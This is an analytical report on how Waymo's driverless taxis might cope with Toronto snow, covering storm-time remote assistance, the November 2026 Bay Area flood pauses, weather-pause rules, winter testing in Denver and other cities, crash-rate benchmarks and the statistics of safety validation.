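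A snowstorm could cause a similar rush of requests. Suppose 300 taxis share 20 remote staff. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once an hour for one minute, which keeps about five staff busy at a time. In a storm, each car needs help after 10 minutes of driving, and each request, though still easy, takes two minutes. The staff can then handle 10 requests a minute, so each car gets help only once every 30 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, two getting help and 18 waiting, so two-thirds of the fleet would be standing still at any moment.

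Storms can also make each question harder for remote staff to answer. Staff depend on the car's cameras, which slush may have blurred, and on a wireless network, which can fail during a long power cut like the one in Toronto's 2013 ice storm.

A taxi can pull over only where there is a gap at the side of the road. After a heavy snowfall, the kerb lane may hold a snowbank or a row of half-buried cars. A driveway may look open but contain enough loose snow to trap the taxi. Even where there is a gap, the passenger may have to climb over the bank to reach the sidewalk or get out on the traffic side. On a side street where snow has narrowed the lane to 2.3 metres, a taxi two metres wide blocks the lane wherever it stops.

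A plough that meets a stopped taxi has to wait or leave a patch of snow around it. If the plough squeezes past, it can leave a ridge against the taxi's wheels, and someone then has to bring a shovel or a tow truck through the same snow. A streetcar cannot go around, so if streetcars run every six minutes, a taxi that blocks the track for half an hour holds up about five. An ambulance blocked on a one-lane street would have to back out and find another way, or its crew would have to walk.

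A stranded passenger also needs heat. If the cabin heater and electronics draw 5 kW, a car with 10 kWh left could run both for two hours. A company could reduce the risk of the heat running out by charging cars earlier when it expects snow, but this would keep them off the road for longer on a day when chargers are already busy.

### The San Francisco floods of November 2026

Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads before this autumn. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road and got stuck. By the next day, Waymo had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and it had already paused service in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Dallas and Houston pauses were precautions ahead of forecast storms. Waymo had recently recalled 3,791 vehicles because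 their software might not stop them for flooded lanes.

On Wednesday 18 November, a line of storms crossed the San Francisco Bay Area during the morning commute. Waymo said it had tracked the weather for hours and reduced its fleet before stopping service, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). But many cars were still on the road when the streets flooded.

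At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes at Oak and Cole streets. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The woman who filmed it said this was the shallowest of the flooded lanes, and the Chronicle reported that other drivers had to go through deeper water to get past. Barmann cited the television station KRON4 as reporting that several Waymos had apparently stalled on Oak Street that morning. Another sat disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

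Passengers had trouble getting help. Edward Frazer wrote that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. It had pulled over more than 10 times, and he could no longer connect to support. If he was right about the time, his trip began around 8:50 a.m., more than two hours before Waymo stopped the service. Amy Gutierrez told the Chronicle that her car stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue while other drivers honked. Company support transferred her to three specialists, who took half an hour to get the car into the right-hand lane.

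Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo told riders through its app that the service had paused because of the weather. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay and lasted for the rest of the day.

The cars were right to avoid deep water. Flooding reached about three feet in part of the Mission District, and at about 10:35 a.m. firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars elsewhere in the city. The danger in May had been that a Waymo would drive into a flood. Waymo's software updates may have worked, because the cars at Oak Street and on Frazer's route stopped short of the water in November. But the cars still had no good way to turn around or get out of everyone else's way.

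Waymo acted earlier the next time, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would pause Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited forecasts of severe rain, public safety advisories and king tides, the highest tides of the year, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The tides would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, and another storm was due on Tuesday. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) described the pause as indefinite, and KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reported on Monday that the company had not announced a restart date.

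Because service stopped at 4 a.m., few people would be in the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed the decision, but he also told residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel before the worst of the weather, and those who followed his advice could not take a Waymo.

### How much the floods say about snow

The floods don't show whether Waymo's cars can recognize ice, brake on packed snow or find a buried lane. Deep water can also disable a car within seconds, and the car may not be able to tell how deep the water is. Snow usually builds up over hours, so a company has more time to bring its cars in, and a car can drive slowly on a few centimetres of snow.

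The stopping problem also applies to snowstorms. In both kinds of storm, many cars can encounter unusual road conditions and request help at the same time, and they can have trouble finding a place to wait. Snow could make this worse because it covers every street, whereas a car may be able to drive around a flooded block. Snow also lasts longer. Bay Area streets can drain in a day, but some of Toronto's narrow streets still needed clearing sixteen days after the January 2026 storm. A service that waited for every street to return to normal would have been shut for more than two weeks.

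### What Waymo has said about pausing for snow

In 2025, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive that "in the immediate future" the company would treat snowfall as a cautious driver would, pausing if the weather was beyond what its technology could handle. David Margines, a Waymo product director, said the company had not yet validated driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground.

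Together, those statements meant that Waymo would not run driverless cars in snow at the time, but they did not specify how long a pause would last. Toronto has snow on the ground on many more days than it snows, so a rule that covered snow on the ground could stop the service on many clear days.

Waymo's October 2025 post on winter driving promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", but neither that post nor the Toronto announcement gives a snowfall rate or road condition at which the cars would stop operating. On 1 September 2026, the company began offering rides to selected members of the public in Denver, a snowy city (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). That service will need a working rule for snow this winter.

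### The cost of pausing too early or too late

Pausing service prevents crashes involving the paused cars. Waymo (2019) cited a US government estimate that weather contributes to 21% of US crashes each year. But some risk remains during a pause, because some riders will drive themselves or take another taxi on the same roads, and others will wait in the cold for a late streetcar. A pause is also most likely in winter weather, which is when riders most need reliable transportation, according to Waymo's winter post.

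A company also has to decide before it knows how bad the storm will be. Suppose Waymo expects heavy snow at 5 p.m. and stops accepting trips at 4. At normal speed, the last trips would end by 4:25 and the cars would reach the depot by 4:55. If the snow arrives at 4:15, the last car still has 40 minutes of normal driving left. At half speed this takes 80 minutes, so the car gets in at 5:35 after driving through the conditions the pause was meant to avoid.

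Stopping earlier would reduce that risk but cause more false alarms. A simple rule is to pause when

p > C / L

Here p is the chance that the storm arrives, C is the loss from pausing, and L is the harm if the storm arrives while the fleet is on the road. If pausing for an evening means losing 2,000 rides, and the company considers having its fleet out in the storm as bad as losing 10,000, it should pause whenever the chance of the storm is above 20%. When the chance is only just above 20%, nearly four out of five pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. Riders may see this as unreliable service, even though the company chose sensibly.

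Better local forecasts would help with both errors. Waymo (2022) noted that weather stations are often at airports, where conditions can differ from those in nearby neighbourhoods. In the January 2026 storm, Toronto's harbour airport received 10 cm more snow than Pearson. Waymo's cars can fill some of these gaps by sharing their measurements, but a paused fleet no longer collects data from the streets, so the company would have less information about road conditions when deciding whether to restart.

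### What a clear weather rule would specify

With a usable rule, riders and city officials would know in advance when service will stop. The values below are illustrative, and Waymo would need winter test results to set real ones.

| Condition | Example of a rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Snowfall rate | Accept no trip if more than 1 cm an hour is likely before the car could finish it and reach the depot | Snow can build up during the trip |
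| Visibility | Leave expressways below 500 m and stop all service below 200 m | Faster cars need to detect hazards sooner |
| Road surface | Avoid streets where the friction coefficient may be below 0.15 | Braking distances become very long |
| Street width | Avoid streets with less than 5 m clear, unless there is a place to pull off | An ambulance has to get past a stopped taxi |
| Remote assistance | Accept no new trips if cars wait more than a minute for an answer | Delays can spread across the fleet |

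The limits should depend on the type of road. On packed snow, a car with a half-second delay before braking needs about 37 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a city street and 137 metres from 80 km/h on an expressway. In the earlier lidar example, heavy snow cut the detection range to about 85 metres. That is enough for the city street, but on the expressway the car would have to slow down or rely on other sensors.

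The width limit would be among the hardest for a taxi service to accept, because it could rule out many of the side streets where people live for days after a storm. Waymo could offer pickups at the nearest cleared corner instead, but this would not work for some passengers, such as those who use wheelchairs.

Waymo needs a separate rule for restarting service. In November, it said in its app that the cars would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear", without defining either condition. The limits for restarting should be stricter than those for stopping, so that service does not repeatedly stop and restart as the snowfall varies. Waymo could first send people to drive a sample of main roads and side streets, then reopen one area at a time.

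The rule should also identify who makes the decision. Waymo staff were in contact with city emergency managers about restarting after the 18 November flood, according to Focal News. The company had described similar coordination to KTVU after a flash-flood warning in December 2025 (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Neither account says whether the city could have kept the cars off the road if Waymo had wanted to restart. In Toronto, the city knows which streets its ploughs have cleared and Waymo knows how its cars are performing, so a workable arrangement would give both a role. A named Waymo manager would approve each restart, but the city could keep an area closed until ploughs and ambulances can get past a stopped taxi.

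## What Waymo's record in other cities shows about snow

Waymo has tested cars in the cold since 2012, but it had no driverless taxi service in a very snowy city until it opened one in Denver this September. Denver's first measurable snow was then unusually late and had still not fallen on 2 December. Waymo's evidence about snow therefore still comes from testing, and its strong safety record comes from cities where it rarely snows.

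### Early tests at Lake Tahoe and in Michigan

The Colorado Sun reported that Waymo tested in snow at Truckee, a mountain town near Lake Tahoe in California. In 2016 the company opened a development centre in Novi, a suburb of Detroit, and in 2017 it announced winter tests on Michigan roads with Chrysler Pacifica minivans. Waymo wanted to see how its sensors performed in wet, cold weather and to train the cars to handle skids on icy, unploughed roads. The minivans used the fourth generation of its system, and Waymo has redesigned the sensors twice since then, so the early tests are weak evidence of how well today's heaters and cleaners work.

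By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, mostly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. If the total was 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km), one busy city taxi could drive that far in a year. Waymo also didn't break the total down by type of snow, so nobody outside the company knows how many of those miles were on lightly dusted roads with good grip and how many were on slush over ice.

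Waymo supplements this driving with simulation. After a rare snowstorm in New Orleans in early 2025, Waymo simulated its cars driving along a snowy Bourbon Street. A simulator can repeat such a storm thousands of times with different traffic, which no test fleet could do. But the results depend on how accurately the simulator models tire grip and snow on the sensors. If the simulated tires grip too well, the simulated car stops at a crosswalk that a real car would slide through. Waymo could check this by repeating its closed-course skids in the simulator and comparing the stopping distances, but its winter post doesn't include that comparison.

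### Denver's test winter

Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in the first week of September 2025, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Its snowfall made Denver look like a good place to prepare for Toronto. The city averages about 142 cm a year, or 119 cm by the thirty-year figure for its airport, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Downtown Toronto averages 121.5 cm. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver, gets less than 13 cm.

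Two Colorado researchers had doubts. Morteza Lahijanian, an aerospace professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked how the cars would read snow-covered signs and whether hail could damage the roof sensors. Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines thought uneven ploughing would be a problem, because software has trouble with the subtle cues people use, such as the edge of a kerb or a snowbank.

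Waymo had little chance to answer them the following winter. Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* lists that winter as the state's warmest in 131 years of records. December was 4.9 °C above normal and February 4.2 °C, and the mountain snowpack was the lowest on record. Statewide, the winter months were only moderately dry, so warmth probably did more than a lack of storms to keep snow off the roads.

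Waymo's vehicles in Denver had a person in the driver's seat throughout this period. Westword, a Denver weekly, reported in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that a dozen of them had been mapping the city for five months by March. Most seem to have been Jaguars. Waymo had promised a mixed fleet that included vehicles with its sixth-generation system, but in March Westword described the Ojai, which carries that system, as a newcomer. The system Waymo is preparing for snow may therefore have missed much of the little winter weather Denver had.

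A winter with fewer snowy days matters because Waymo has so little experience driving in snow. If 12 test cars each drove 150 km a day, ten fewer snowy days would mean 18,000 km less driving in snow. That would be a sizeable share of the distance Waymo had driven in snow by October 2025.

Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp replied that the company's cars had encountered plenty of bad weather elsewhere, including heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest, freezing rain in the Northeast and routine snowstorms in Minneapolis. She said that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. On 3 March, Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snowy conditions in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The videos are evidence that the cars can drive in some snow, but because Waymo chose which clips to release, they can't show how often a specialist had to take over.

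Karp also named problems Waymo was still working on, including finding pickup points around snowbanks, timing battery charging in freezing weather, and fitting the service around road maintenance and closures.

### From test cars to public rides

Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* reports that Waymo moved the people in its Denver cars from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then ran the cars empty. The last stage before opening took place in summer, since the Ojais had been carrying Waymo employees for more than a month by the third week of August (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon."*).

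Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, several months after its original target of early 2026. Its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) announced the opening along with two others the same day, bringing Waymo's total to 14 cities. Dozens of Ojais served selected riders across 60 square miles (about 155 km²), covering most of Denver. The cars did not use freeways or go to the airport at first, but Waymo planned to add both.

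TNW reported that Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. The company has compared how they behave in worsening conditions to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Waiting can work in a summer downpour, but roads may stay slippery for days after a snowstorm.

Denver usually has its first accumulating snow around 19 October. On 2 December this year it had still had none, and the city was close to its record for the latest first snow, set on 10 December 2021, according to Lockley (2026), in *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains*. Two storms in the forecast had a chance of bringing the first accumulating snow. Waymo's first three months of driverless service in Denver therefore provide no record of whether its cars carry riders, pause or get stuck on snowy streets.

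The first storm will be informative even if Waymo pauses the service, because outsiders could compare the times it stops and resumes accepting trips with the snowfall and ploughing. If the cars keep running, residents will film the ones that get stuck, but only Waymo will know how many trips went smoothly. A few videos, whether from residents or from Waymo, could therefore give a misleading picture of the service.

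### Detroit, Minneapolis and Washington

Denver gets a similar amount of snow to Toronto, but it is not the closest match because its snow is often drier and strong sun tends to melt it sooner. Waymo's tests in other cities could cover some of the winter conditions that Denver lacks.

| City | Waymo's activity | Winter compared with Toronto's |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Public driverless rides since September 2026 | Similar snowfall, but often drier snow that melts sooner |
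| Detroit | Snow testing and a planned service | Similar snowfall and temperatures |
| Minneapolis | Testing since November 2025 | Colder, with longer-lasting snow |
| Washington | Winter testing | Much less snow, often close to freezing |

Detroit is the best comparison for Toronto. Both are near the Great Lakes, and Detroit's temperature often crosses the freezing point, which brings the wet snow and refrozen slush that are hardest on sensors and tires. If Waymo's cars drove well through a Detroit winter, that would be stronger evidence for Toronto than the same result in Denver. Waymo has released video from Detroit and described Midwestern storms as rigorous testing, but in neither case did it say how far its cars had driven in snow or how often a person had taken over.

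In Minneapolis, Waymo began driving on 20 November 2025 with Jaguars and the Zeekr vehicles later called Ojais. Waymo (2025) said then that it was still validating its sixth-generation system for snow and ice. Frank Douma, a transport-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News that state regulations might determine when the cars can run, much as a ground stop keeps planes from taking off in bad weather. This winter, the Minneapolis area had gone longer without any snow by 22 November than in any earlier year, according to CBS News' *Twin Cities set record for latest first snowfall* (2026).

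Snowstorms are less frequent in Washington, and a city with fewer ploughs may take longer to clear a moderate snowfall. Washington's roads could so be a reasonable test of driving through slush and on partly cleared streets, although a winter there would not show how the cars cope with snowbanks that last for weeks.

Munich could also provide evidence before Toronto opens. Waymo planned to begin mapping the city this autumn for a service in late 2027. In the European Union, regulators approve an operational design domain that includes weather limits, and a car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop, when it reaches the edge of that domain. Waymo would have to define its snow limits for European regulators in a way it has not done publicly in North America.

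### What the 270-million-mile analysis measures

Waymo's strongest safety evidence is its comparison with human drivers. The company's September 2026 safety analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) up to the end of June. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

For its benchmark, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

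1. Collect police-reported crashes and estimates of distance driven for ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates.
2. Raise the number of human injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police. Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government, so a comparison without this step would favour human drivers.
3. Divide each city into small areas and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
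4. Divide the crashes by the distance to get a rate, then compare it with Waymo's rate for crashes of the same severity, whoever was at fault.

The third step can change the result considerably. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their citywide average is four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.2. A Waymo rate of 0.94 would be 82% below that benchmark, but only about three-quarters below the citywide average. In July, Waymo published a post, *Not All Miles are Equal*, on why time and location matter in such comparisons.

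The adjustment can't account for snowy winters because the data doesn't include any. The miles were driven in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and the data ends two months before the Denver service opened. The analysis is good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid many of the crashes caused by distraction, drunk driving and speeding. Those advantages should carry over to Toronto, where people also drive drunk and distracted. But the analysis provides almost no evidence about whether the cars choose a safe speed on packed snow.

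Once Waymo adds snowy cities, its overall crash rate could hide a high rate in snow. Suppose human drivers in such a city have four injury crashes per million miles on clear roads and eight on snowy roads, and a tenth of the miles are on snow. Their overall rate is 4.4. Now suppose Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the human rate on clear roads but twice as high on snow. Its overall rate would be about 2.25, or 49% lower than the human rate, so the company could truthfully advertise about half as many crashes per mile despite having twice as many in snow.

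Pausing service in snow can also distort the comparison with human drivers. If the same company stopped its cars whenever snow covered the road, its crash rate would be 0.72. That would be 84% below the human rate for the whole year instead of 82%, even though its driving on clear roads had not changed. A fair benchmark for Denver or Toronto would therefore leave out the human crashes that happened while the cars were parked, and Waymo should publish the figures for snow separately.

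The crash count also leaves out cars that get stuck without hitting anything, such as a taxi that blocks a plough for an hour. Some crashes depend on how other people drive. Westword reported three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, and authorities did not consider any of them the company's fault. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. Ice makes that kind of collision more likely, so a car that rarely causes crashes in Phoenix could still be in more crashes in a Toronto winter.

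### Whether the software carries over to new places

Waymo argues that it does not need to relearn how to drive in each city. Its winter post described one system that could handle both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* quoted the company's claim that data from snowier cities would prepare the entire fleet for harsher conditions.

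Waymo's growth supports part of this argument. It launched its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and now serves 14 cities with different street layouts, traffic laws and driving habits. It opened three of them on one day, which would have been very difficult if each had needed its own software. A cyclist in Tampa moves much like a cyclist in Los Angeles, so a car that recognizes one will probably recognize the other.

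Adapting to new weather is harder than adapting to new streets because snow changes the sensor data, the road surface and other people's behaviour at once. Data from elsewhere should still help. In the Waterloo experiment, training on snowy drives recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

Waymo probably has enough data from last winter to test its claim directly. It could train one version of its software without Detroit snow data and another with it, then test both on Detroit recordings that neither had used. If the first version mistook ice for normal road 2.1% of the time and the second 2%, that would strongly support Waymo's argument. If the results were 6% and 2%, the software would need training on local winter data, and Waymo would need a long test period in Toronto. Waymo has not published such a comparison in its posts about winter driving.

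Cars that share software also share its mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo found that its software had predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the two vehicles pointed in different directions. The collisions led to one of the recalls that Westword listed, which for Waymo means a software update. A car sliding sideways on ice also moves in a different direction from the one it faces. Waymo's fix for the towing error may also help with sliding cars, but the company would need to check.

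### Construction zones as a comparison

Construction zones provide the best available evidence of how Waymo's cars handle roads that no longer match the map. As on a snowy street, a mapped lane may be closed, traffic may follow a temporary path, and unfamiliar objects may stand where the road used to be clear.

Waymo paused freeway rides across the United States in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed lanes, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Waymo expected to resume soon with updated software, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it recalled about 3,800 vehicles over the problem. By August the company again described freeway rides as available in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

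On 17 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The spring update had evidently not solved the problem well enough for the regulator. Waymo's cars also had trouble at lower speeds, and in August one got stuck among cones and lane closures in the middle of Colfax Avenue, a main street in Denver.

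This is a warning for Toronto because Waymo's cars have encountered construction far more often than snow. They have met cones in every city Waymo serves and in every season, over hundreds of millions of miles. If they still misread some closed lanes, Waymo is unlikely to have discovered every way a snowbank can change a street from tens of thousands of miles in snow.

The comparison is limited because the incidents behind the recall and the California order happened on freeways, where cars have less time to react and Waymo has less experience than on city streets. A closed construction lane can also look drivable between the cones, while a deep snowbank is a solid object that lidar detects easily.

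Waymo found a fault, paused, changed the software and resumed, but within months a regulator stopped the same kind of driving again. The company could find new construction zones for testing within days. A fix for a winter fault that appears in Toronto in March may have to wait until December for a proper test on local snow, so each failed correction could add a year's delay.

### Other automated vehicles in Toronto

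Another company, Gatik, which automates delivery trucks, has already run driverless vehicles around Toronto. It began working with the grocery chain Loblaw in 2020 and took the safety driver out of its trucks there in 2022. The trucks carried groceries from a distribution site to stores along fixed, repeated routes.

That makes winter driving much more manageable. Engineers can study every intersection on a short route, and the operator can choose roads that ploughs clear early. The operator can also check the whole route before a truck leaves and delay the grocery delivery if one hill is icy. A truck has no passengers who might have to climb over a snowbank, and it ends each trip at a loading dock that staff can keep clear. But a heavier vehicle does more damage if it slides, so Gatik still has to judge grip carefully.

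Gatik's work is therefore evidence that an automated vehicle can operate without a driver in the region, but it is weak evidence for a taxi service whose riders choose their destinations. Waymo could similarly start its winter service on a small network of main roads that crews clear first, but this would limit where riders could go.

Magna, an Ontario car-parts maker, planned a smaller Toronto pilot with compact, low-speed delivery vehicles on city streets, but cancelled it. Low speed helps on ice, but a small, slow vehicle can still get stuck in deep ruts or hold up traffic on a street with one usable lane. Companies end pilots for many reasons, including cost, so the cancellation doesn't show that the vehicles couldn't handle snow. Toronto did lose a chance to learn how automated vehicles operate around ploughs, parked cars and snowbanks on its own streets before Waymo's arrival.

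## What the human-driven pilot must show

A person will sit at the wheel of every Waymo car in Toronto until the company judges that its software can drive alone. Manual driving gives Waymo recordings of the streets and of how people handle them in winter. Supervised autonomous driving also shows how its software drives on snow and how often an autonomous specialist has to step in. A Toronto fleet is unlikely to drive enough snowy miles before 2028 to prove that serious crashes would be rare, so Waymo will also need evidence from simulation, test tracks and other cities.

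### What Waymo can learn while people drive

Manual drives supply the map and also record how people drive in a Toronto winter. On a rutted side street, the sensors can measure how fast the driver goes, how much space she leaves behind the car ahead, and who gives way when two cars meet. Waymo could use these measurements as a reference for its software. If careful drivers average 22 km/h on a snowy street where the software would choose 40, engineers should find out why. The human speed may also be wrong, since plenty of people drive too fast on ice without crashing.

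Waymo can also run its software in the background while a person drives, then compare the software's plan with what the driver did. This works well for finding objects that the software missed, but less well for judging its decisions. Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s² for a car sliding towards an intersection, and the software would have kept going. Two seconds later, the software's car would be four metres ahead of the real one. The recording would no longer match its position, and the other driver in the recording is reacting to a car that slowed down.

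In August, Waymo called this kind of replay "insufficient" because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the software does. Supervised driving avoids this problem because the software's choices affect real traffic. Its logs contain what the software detected, predicted and planned, along with every near miss and takeover.

Waymo's software may not start driving in Toronto, with a person at the wheel, before the snow melts. In Philadelphia, Waymo's cars arrived in the summer of 2025 and the software was driving them this way by December, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). If Toronto also takes about five months, the software would start driving there in March 2027. It could start sooner, since Reynolds's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that the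 first phase, starting this autumn, includes both mapping and test runs with a driver.

### Why a takeover count misleads

Engineers call a takeover a disengagement, and California publishes the number for each company that tests there. In one year of those figures, Waymo's test cars had 0.076 takeovers per 1,000 miles, or about one every 13,000 miles, and those of its rival Cruise had 0.082, or about one every 12,000, according to Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension came several years after those figures, but nobody could have predicted the companies' different records from such similar takeover rates.

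The number of takeovers depends on the specialist as well as the software. Two specialists might each supervise 1,000 km of snowy driving in which the software would cause two collisions if nobody stopped it. One, nervous on ice, might take over 30 times and the other six. Both would prevent the two collisions, but the first car's takeover rate would be five times as high.

A company can also lower its rate without improving the software, by keeping to ploughed main roads or ending the day's test when a storm gets heavy. If managers praise low numbers, specialists may wait longer to intervene, which is dangerous on a surface where the car needs 63 metres to stop.

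The count also misses mistakes that have no consequences. A car that crosses black ice at 40 km/h on an empty street may need no takeover, even though it could not have stopped for a child. Waymo should therefore report risky speeds and long slides whether or not anyone intervened, and separate takeovers that prevented a likely collision from those that prevented a minor delay.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

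To sort takeovers this way, Waymo has to estimate what would have happened if the specialist had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) calls this counterfactual, or "what if", simulation.

1. Start at the moment of the takeover, with the recorded position and speed of the car and everything near it.
2. Leave the software in control of the simulated car and calculate its path over the next few seconds.
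3. Predict how nearby drivers and pedestrians would have responded.
4. Check for a collision or near miss, and estimate how severe it would have been.

Waymo keeps the event in a library of scenarios, so a single frightening moment on a Toronto hill can be used to test later versions of the software.

On snow, a small difference in grip can change the simulation's result. Say a specialist takes over at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, just as the software begins its hardest possible stop. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, the simulated car stops in about 14 metres and the event counts as a near miss. At 0.20, it needs nearly 18 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. The Finnish road-camera software described earlier had an average error about twice the difference between those two coefficients.

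If the specialist brakes hard enough during the takeover to trigger the anti-lock brakes, the car's deceleration shows how much grip the road had. After a gentle takeover, Waymo would know only a lower limit on the grip. It could then run the simulation at many plausible grip values and report the share of runs that end in a collision.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* notes that these simulations cover only seconds, and that future models may produce different outcomes. A few seconds may be too short in winter, because a car braking from 40 km/h on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 takes 11 seconds to stop. Running the simulation longer makes its result depend more on guesses about what other people would do.

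### How many snowy miles would be enough

Even a perfect record is weak evidence if it is short. If serious collisions happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

exp(−rn)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so this 95% upper limit is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one per million miles, Waymo would need about 3 million clean miles (4.8 million km). A clean record must contain no collisions and no cases where a specialist prevented one, or the test would measure the specialists' performance.

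Snow falls in downtown Toronto on about 40 days a year. If Waymo had 100 cars in the city and each drove 100 miles (160 km) in snowy conditions on 40 days a year, they would cover 400,000 snowy miles each winter and take 7.5 winters to reach 3 million. Any collision during that time would lengthen the test.

| Collisions during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below one per million | Winters for 100 cars |
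|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 11.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 15.7 |

A good system could easily fail a test that requires 3 million miles without a collision. If its true rate were one collision per 2 million miles, half the target rate, it would have only a 22% chance of passing. A poor system could also look good for a single winter. At one collision every 200,000 miles, it would still have a 14% chance of driving 400,000 miles without one.

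If service starts in January 2028, Waymo will have had one full winter and the first few weeks of another. A launch in the summer or autumn of 2028 would come after two full winters. But if people do most of the driving this winter, only the winter of 2027–28 will provide much evidence about the software. If the software has no collisions that winter, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 7.5 per million miles.

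The mileage required depends heavily on the target. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a procedure based on ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design falls short. The company picks a benchmark, derives an acceptable level of risk from it, and sets tests with clear pass marks. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles on snowy roads, the invented figure used earlier, and Waymo aims for half that. It would need to drive 750,000 miles without an injury crash, which would take the assumed fleet just under two winters. That is feasible in theory, although the fleet in Toronto today is far smaller.

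These calculations assume that all snowy miles are alike, but a hundred cars driving through the same storm meet much the same snow. If freezing rain fell on two of the 40 days, the fleet would drive only 20,000 miles in it. Even with no collisions over that distance, the true rate in freezing rain could plausibly be as high as 150 per million miles, so the number of separate storms matters as well as the mileage.

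The software also changes during the test. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, applied the same statistics to deaths in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He calculated that Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatality to show that it matched human drivers, who have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. That would have taken 23 years at the 50,000 five-mile rides a week he assumed. Waymo has since grown so fast that distance is no longer the main obstacle in warm cities.

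He also considers it unrealistic to assume, as the calculation does, that an update never introduces a new defect. This objection applies more strongly to snow because Waymo would replace its software many times over 7.5 winters, so much of the record would come from versions it no longer used.

### What simulation, test tracks and other cities can add

The problem is an old one. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 study on how many miles a company would have to drive to demonstrate reliability, and takes from it that other measures are needed. One way to do with fewer miles is to divide the crash rate into two parts:

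crash rate = dangerous situations per mile × chance that each one ends in a crash

Road driving can measure how often a hazard occurs. If another car slides through a stop sign in front of a Waymo once every 2,000 snowy miles, a fleet driving 400,000 snowy miles would record about 200 cases. Waymo could then simulate thousands of variations of each case. If one run in 1,000 ended in a crash, this hazard would add 0.5 crashes per million snowy miles. If the simulated tires had too much grip and the true crash rate were one in 200, it would add 2.5.

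The simulated drivers also have to respond realistically. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which surrounding traffic reacts when the Waymo car brakes or swerves. In its August post, Waymo described an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in both road and simulated miles, and a separate safety layer in the car that checks every planned path against traffic laws and the limits of physics. On snow, those limits depend on grip. If the planner and the safety layer used the same wrong grip estimate, the check could approve a stop that the tires can't make. Waymo has not said whether the two estimates are separate.

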